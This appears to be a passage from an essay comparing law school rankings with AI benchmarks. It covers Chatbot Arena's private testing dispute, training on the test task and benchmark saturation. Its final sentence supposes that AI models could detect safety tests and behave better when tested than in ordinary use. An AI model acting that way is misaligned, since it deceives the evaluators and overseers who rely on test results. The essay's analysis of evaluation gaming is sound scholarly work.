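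The evidence is thin. Muller's figures from January 2023 provide a baseline for jobs. Of 35,713 graduates, 332 had full-time, long-term jobs that were funded by their law schools and either required passing the bar or gave an advantage to people with a law degree. Another 427 were in further study. Both groups had counted for less under the old formula and now received full credit. Together they made up about 2% of graduates nationally, but 17% at Yale and 8.7% at Stanford. Muller wondered whether the totals would climb now that the incentives had changed. The figures describe the situation before the change, so they don't show whether the totals rose.

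Later figures would still be hard to interpret, because schools might fund more jobs when other employers hire less, and no law schools remain under the old formula for comparison. LSAT medians are an even less certain guide. Stake and Alexeev found that a school's bar passage rate depends on the LSAT scores of the students it admitted several years earlier, so a school that wants better bar results may keep paying for high scorers even though the LSAT now counts for less than half as much in the ranking. ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings* also reports that law schools were already using scholarships to compete for the best students by the 1950s, before the ranking existed.

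The new formula could also provide a fresh test of Stake's echo, because it moved some schools' overall ranks far from their reputation ranks. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings And Overall Rankings* (2026) puts Regent 183rd for reputation among academics but 91st overall. If academics simply repeated the overall ranking, a gap this large should not have persisted. Their ratings may still be moving slowly towards it, which one year's figures can't show.

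### Stanford, Yale and the 2026 ranking

In April 2026 Stanford took first place alone, and Yale fell to a tie for second with Chicago. Yale had held or shared first place in every ranking since 1990, including a tie with Stanford in each of the previous three years.

Employment was part of the reason. Of Stanford's 199 graduates in 2024, 98.4% had full-time, long-term jobs or were in further study. At Yale, the figure was 96.2% of 215 graduates. The gap of 2.2 percentage points equals about five Yale graduates. If graduates of both schools had the same chance of finding work, a gap at least this large would appear in about one year in six.

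Stanford also benefited from where its graduates take the bar exam. More than 95% passed at both Stanford and Yale, but U.S. News gives extra credit for passing in a state with a lower pass rate. Most Stanford graduates take the exam in California, where the pass rate is lower than in New York, the main state for Yale graduates. Muller told Bloomberg Government that "little changes can make the difference" when schools are so close.

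The new formula also encourages schools to fund jobs for their own graduates. In this example, Yale could have closed the employment gap by funding about five more fellowships for graduates without jobs. The employment rate would not show whether this was gaming, with jobs created mainly to improve the figure, or a real benefit, with graduates doing useful legal work that nobody else would pay for.

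AccessLex, a legal education nonprofit, objects to the 58% weight on outcomes for a different reason. In an August 2026 proposal, reported by TaxProf Blog, it argues that jobs and bar results also reflect how well prepared students were when they arrived and the conditions they graduate into. It wants to judge schools by value added, an estimate of how much the school itself contributed. Ryan published a ranking based on a similar idea in 2019.

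Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of one school's graduates pass the bar, when 96% of students with similar LSAT scores and college grades would usually pass. At another school, 85% pass, against an expected 78%. The first school has the higher pass rate, but it is one point below its expected rate, while the second is seven points above. If rankings used this difference, a school would gain much less from buying high LSAT scores, because a stronger class would also raise its expected pass rate.

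Schools could still react to such a measure in unhelpful ways, such as looking for applicants whose chances are better than their scores suggest or discouraging weak students from taking the exam. The estimate would also depend on which student differences the model included, so schools would have a reason to recruit for any strength it left out.

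## Do benchmarks change AI research in the same way?

A benchmark is a shared set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard ranks models by their results. Benchmarks give AI developers the kind of public score that U.S. News gives law schools. Researchers who criticise these scores usually cite Goodhart's law. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, comes closer to the sociology of rankings and cites a 1998 article by Espeland and Stevens, but only for the general complaint that numbers leave out quality. The comparison with law schools therefore extends Espeland and Sauder's account, and the researchers cited below did not set out to test this comparison.

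### How AI research came to rely on benchmarks

Around 1960, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten letters and numbers. Each laboratory tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which method was best. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, made a comparison possible. They asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. One method, which its inventors had reported as 78.4% accurate, was only 19.6% accurate on the new data. Other laboratories asked for the cards, and Highleyman offered to post copies at cost. He warned that the set was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard, but it was available and researchers kept using it.

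In the 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA built shared tests into its funding, an approach that became known as the Common Task Framework. Researchers worked on the same task with the same data, and a government standards institute scored their systems. Orr and Kang credit the idea to a DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, but Koch and Peterson (2024) say in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that Allen Sears proposed it in 1985 and Wayne ran the first competition in 1987. Funders had lost trust in AI after years of inflated promises, and the scores let them judge progress without relying on the researchers' own claims.

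Some researchers disliked this at first, and one compared it to being "in first grade again", but they soon began testing their own systems as often as every hour. Campolo reports that the linguist Mark Liberman likened the routine to a gambling game and called it addictive. An AI researcher could get a new result the same day, while the law school administrators who came to judge themselves by rank had to wait a year.

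Benchmarks also replaced an older way of judging work. The senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a field so small that everybody knew each other, where a good demonstration was one that amazed people. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as the field grew too large to judge work that way.

The Netflix Prize turned the shared test into a public contest. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. About 40,000 teams formed, and a public leaderboard showed their progress. The winning team reached the target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms. Netflix never used the combination, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company had also moved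 into streaming, where it could record what people watched, so predicting their ratings mattered less to it.

### Commensuration and redirected effort

GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, is an example of commensuration in AI. It covers nine tasks, and a model's overall score is the simple average of its results, which Campolo calls a somewhat arbitrary choice. A model that scored 90 at recognising paraphrases and 50 at working out what a sentence implies would tie with one that scored 70 at both, if they did equally well on the other tasks, even though the two would suit different uses. The U.S. News weights are open to the same objection. But a GLUE score does not depend on how other models do, so all models can raise their scores at once, whereas law schools cannot all move up their ranking together.

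The strongest evidence that benchmarks redirected research comes from the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Koch and Peterson estimated how often AI researchers published on different techniques between 1993 and 2018. For most of that time several families of methods competed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number of papers on other methods stayed level even though the field was growing fast.

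Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks encouraged this concentration. Leading conferences came to expect record scores, and the safest way to get one was to slightly improve the leading method. Other qualities then counted for less. Machine learning papers used to include graphs of accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables showing only accuracy have largely replaced those graphs. Law schools similarly gave up aims that the U.S. News formula ignored.

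Benchmarks were one of several causes. Graphics processors made large networks practical, and technology companies had the data and money to build them. Researchers would presumably have moved to a much better method even without a leaderboard. No comparable field had deep learning without benchmarks, so the history cannot show how much benchmarks narrowed AI research. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls the relationship between benchmarks and large networks a "symbiosis" because benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and the networks are so opaque that it is hard to judge them in any other way.

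The pressure also varies across computer science. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight researchers about leaderboards for language models. Those who worked on language felt they had to compare their results with the best published scores, while those in human–computer interaction, systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about these leaderboards, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. Nearly all distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, much as deans did with U.S. News, though no dean could have been unaware of U.S. News. The sample is tiny and recruitment began in one university department, so the study can show that some researchers escape the pressure but not how many.

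### Can a leading method stay ahead because it leads?

For a self-fulfilling prophecy to occur in AI, success on a benchmark would have to bring resources that produce more success. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this happens. An established method benefits from years of tuning, suitable hardware and tested training recipes, and a new one has to rebuild much of this before it can compete. For example, neural networks for translation existed by 1997, but older statistical systems stayed ahead until computing power, data and training methods had improved.

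Benchmarks may delay a change of leader, but they also make it hard to ignore a challenger that has clearly won. When a neural network finally won at ImageNet by a wide margin, the result helped an unfashionable method displace its rivals within a few years. The top of the law school ranking was far more stable.

A more direct feedback loop is possible on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, which chess also uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

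$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

Here *s* is a model's score. Excluding ties, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. A high score therefore brings more comparisons, which can give the developer more examples of what voters ask. If the developer trains on those examples, its next model may score higher still. Universities similarly gave larger budgets to law schools that rose in the ranking.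 Singh and colleagues showed that developers had unequal access to the data, but not how much each company used it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues examined two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had ten in the first three months of that year. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

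Publishing only the best result inflates a score because every score depends partly on luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model made by the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference could easily be chance. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from that chance. The margins of about 20 points imply a typical error of about 11 points, so the better of two identical copies would on average score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. LMArena estimates a smaller effect, of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The estimates differ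 largely because chance affects scores less as votes accumulate. For the same reason, LMArena says, the effect disappears as new visitors vote on the published model.

Meta's 27 versions presumably differed, so Meta could also have found a better model by choosing among them. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing. If Meta did find a better model, only part of the higher score would come from gaming, and the rest would be a real improvement, at least as judged by Arena voters.

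The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may do this if the site has capacity, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own site and many of its critics worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. LMArena did agree to one change. If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena will mark the published score as provisional until it receives 2,000 new votes.

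### Training for the test

Rankings changed the daily work of law schools' careers staff, and benchmarks can change the work of training a model in a similar way. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) distinguishes two ways of optimising for a test. The more serious is contamination, in which the developer trains the model on the test questions themselves. In the milder form, the developer only knows what the test is like and prepares the model for it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task".

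If one AI model has practised thousands of multiple-choice questions and another has not, the gap in their scores reflects both their ability and their preparation. Students' marks are hard to compare for the same reason when one has spent a month on past papers and the other has only taken the course, even if neither saw the exam in advance. Removing the test questions from the training data would not solve this, because the problem arises even when neither model has seen them. For a fair comparison, both models would first need the same preparation.

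Singh and colleagues tested how much such preparation helps by training versions of a model with the same budget but different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. They evaluated the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions like those Arena visitors ask. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve its performance on the other tasks they tried.

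LMArena replies that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result does not show that scores in the real Arena would rise as much. Singh and colleagues point to a correlation of 98.6% between scores on the two tests. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specially for either test, as Goodhart described. The experiment is good evidence that such training can raise a benchmark score without improving the model generally, but weaker evidence of how much it distorts the public leaderboard.

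### Many benchmarks, often short-lived

AI has no single ranking as dominant as that of U.S. News. Baack and colleagues recorded the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases, and 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

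AI developers have even more freedom than business school deans, who could cite whichever ranking suited them. Developers can choose among hundreds of benchmarks or write their own. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from a developer that then used them to promote its own model. Developers can also choose how to describe a result. Only 53.7% of the announcements that cited LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, presented it as a programming test. Others put it under headings such as "reasoning" or "cost-efficient intelligence".

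Having many benchmarks weakens the influence of each, but it also makes the published results less useful for comparing models. It may not reduce the pressure on research, because the popular benchmarks test similar things. Ten of the 15 most popular include mathematics, so a developer that ignored any one of them would still have a strong reason to improve its models' mathematical ability.

AI researchers also replace benchmarks much faster than U.S. News revises its formula. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it can no longer separate them. Researchers then write a harder one, as when SuperGLUE followed GLUE. Nearly 72% of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025 were no more than three years old. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the leading benchmarks had largely saturated by mid-2026.

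This turnover limits how long developers can benefit from gaming one test, but it doesn't guarantee that they will drop a bad one. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam that Baack and colleagues counted came after that report. Law schools also kept using a ranking whose faults they knew well.

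### The case for benchmarks

Koch and Peterson worry about how narrow AI research is, but they also conclude that its most dramatic progress came largely because of benchmarks. The first DARPA competitions, for example, settled a dispute about statistical speech recognition that years of argument had not. Many linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering", but a statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based one in 1987 and won decisively the next year.

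The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the strongest general defence of benchmarks. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians wanted test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet and competed over it for years. This reuse should have ruined the results, yet Hardt writes that "benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning." His explanation is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are too high. Suppose three models score 90, 85 and 80 on an old test but 75, 70 and 65 on a new one. The old test overstated all three scores but put the models in the right order, which is what a researcher needs to choose the best method.

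This defence works better for broad differences than for first place. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares a leaderboard's ranking with one based on each model's estimated general ability, after allowing for noise. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. Muller's advice to trust law schools' broad groups more than their exact ranks seems to apply here too.

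Good evidence sometimes also comes from outside the leaderboard. Every two years, biologists hold a competition to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and check the predictions against measured shapes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved this task, and its results were so useful that the work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The competition score remained a good measure even though developers aimed at it, because a high score required the ability that biologists wanted. It did not require an explanation of how proteins fold, and Koch and Peterson note that AlphaFold did not provide one.

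Successes like this come from problems with clear answers, such as protein structure. Campolo quotes one researcher's view that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the Common Task Framework. That may be because benchmarks cause progress, or because people build them where progress is easiest to measure. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks worked well for testing whether machines can behave intelligently. They doubt that benchmarks will work as well for testing whether machines are safe or aligned with human values, because people first have to agree on what would count as success. Legal education presents a similar difficulty.

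Developers do not yet compete publicly on safety to the same extent. None of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues recorded tested it, since companies usually put such results in separate technical documents. If developers did compete on safety scores, they would have the same reasons to prepare for the test or publish selectively. Models could also react by detecting a safety test and behaving better than they do in ordinary use, which would make their scores reactive in the sense that Campbell gave the word in 1957.
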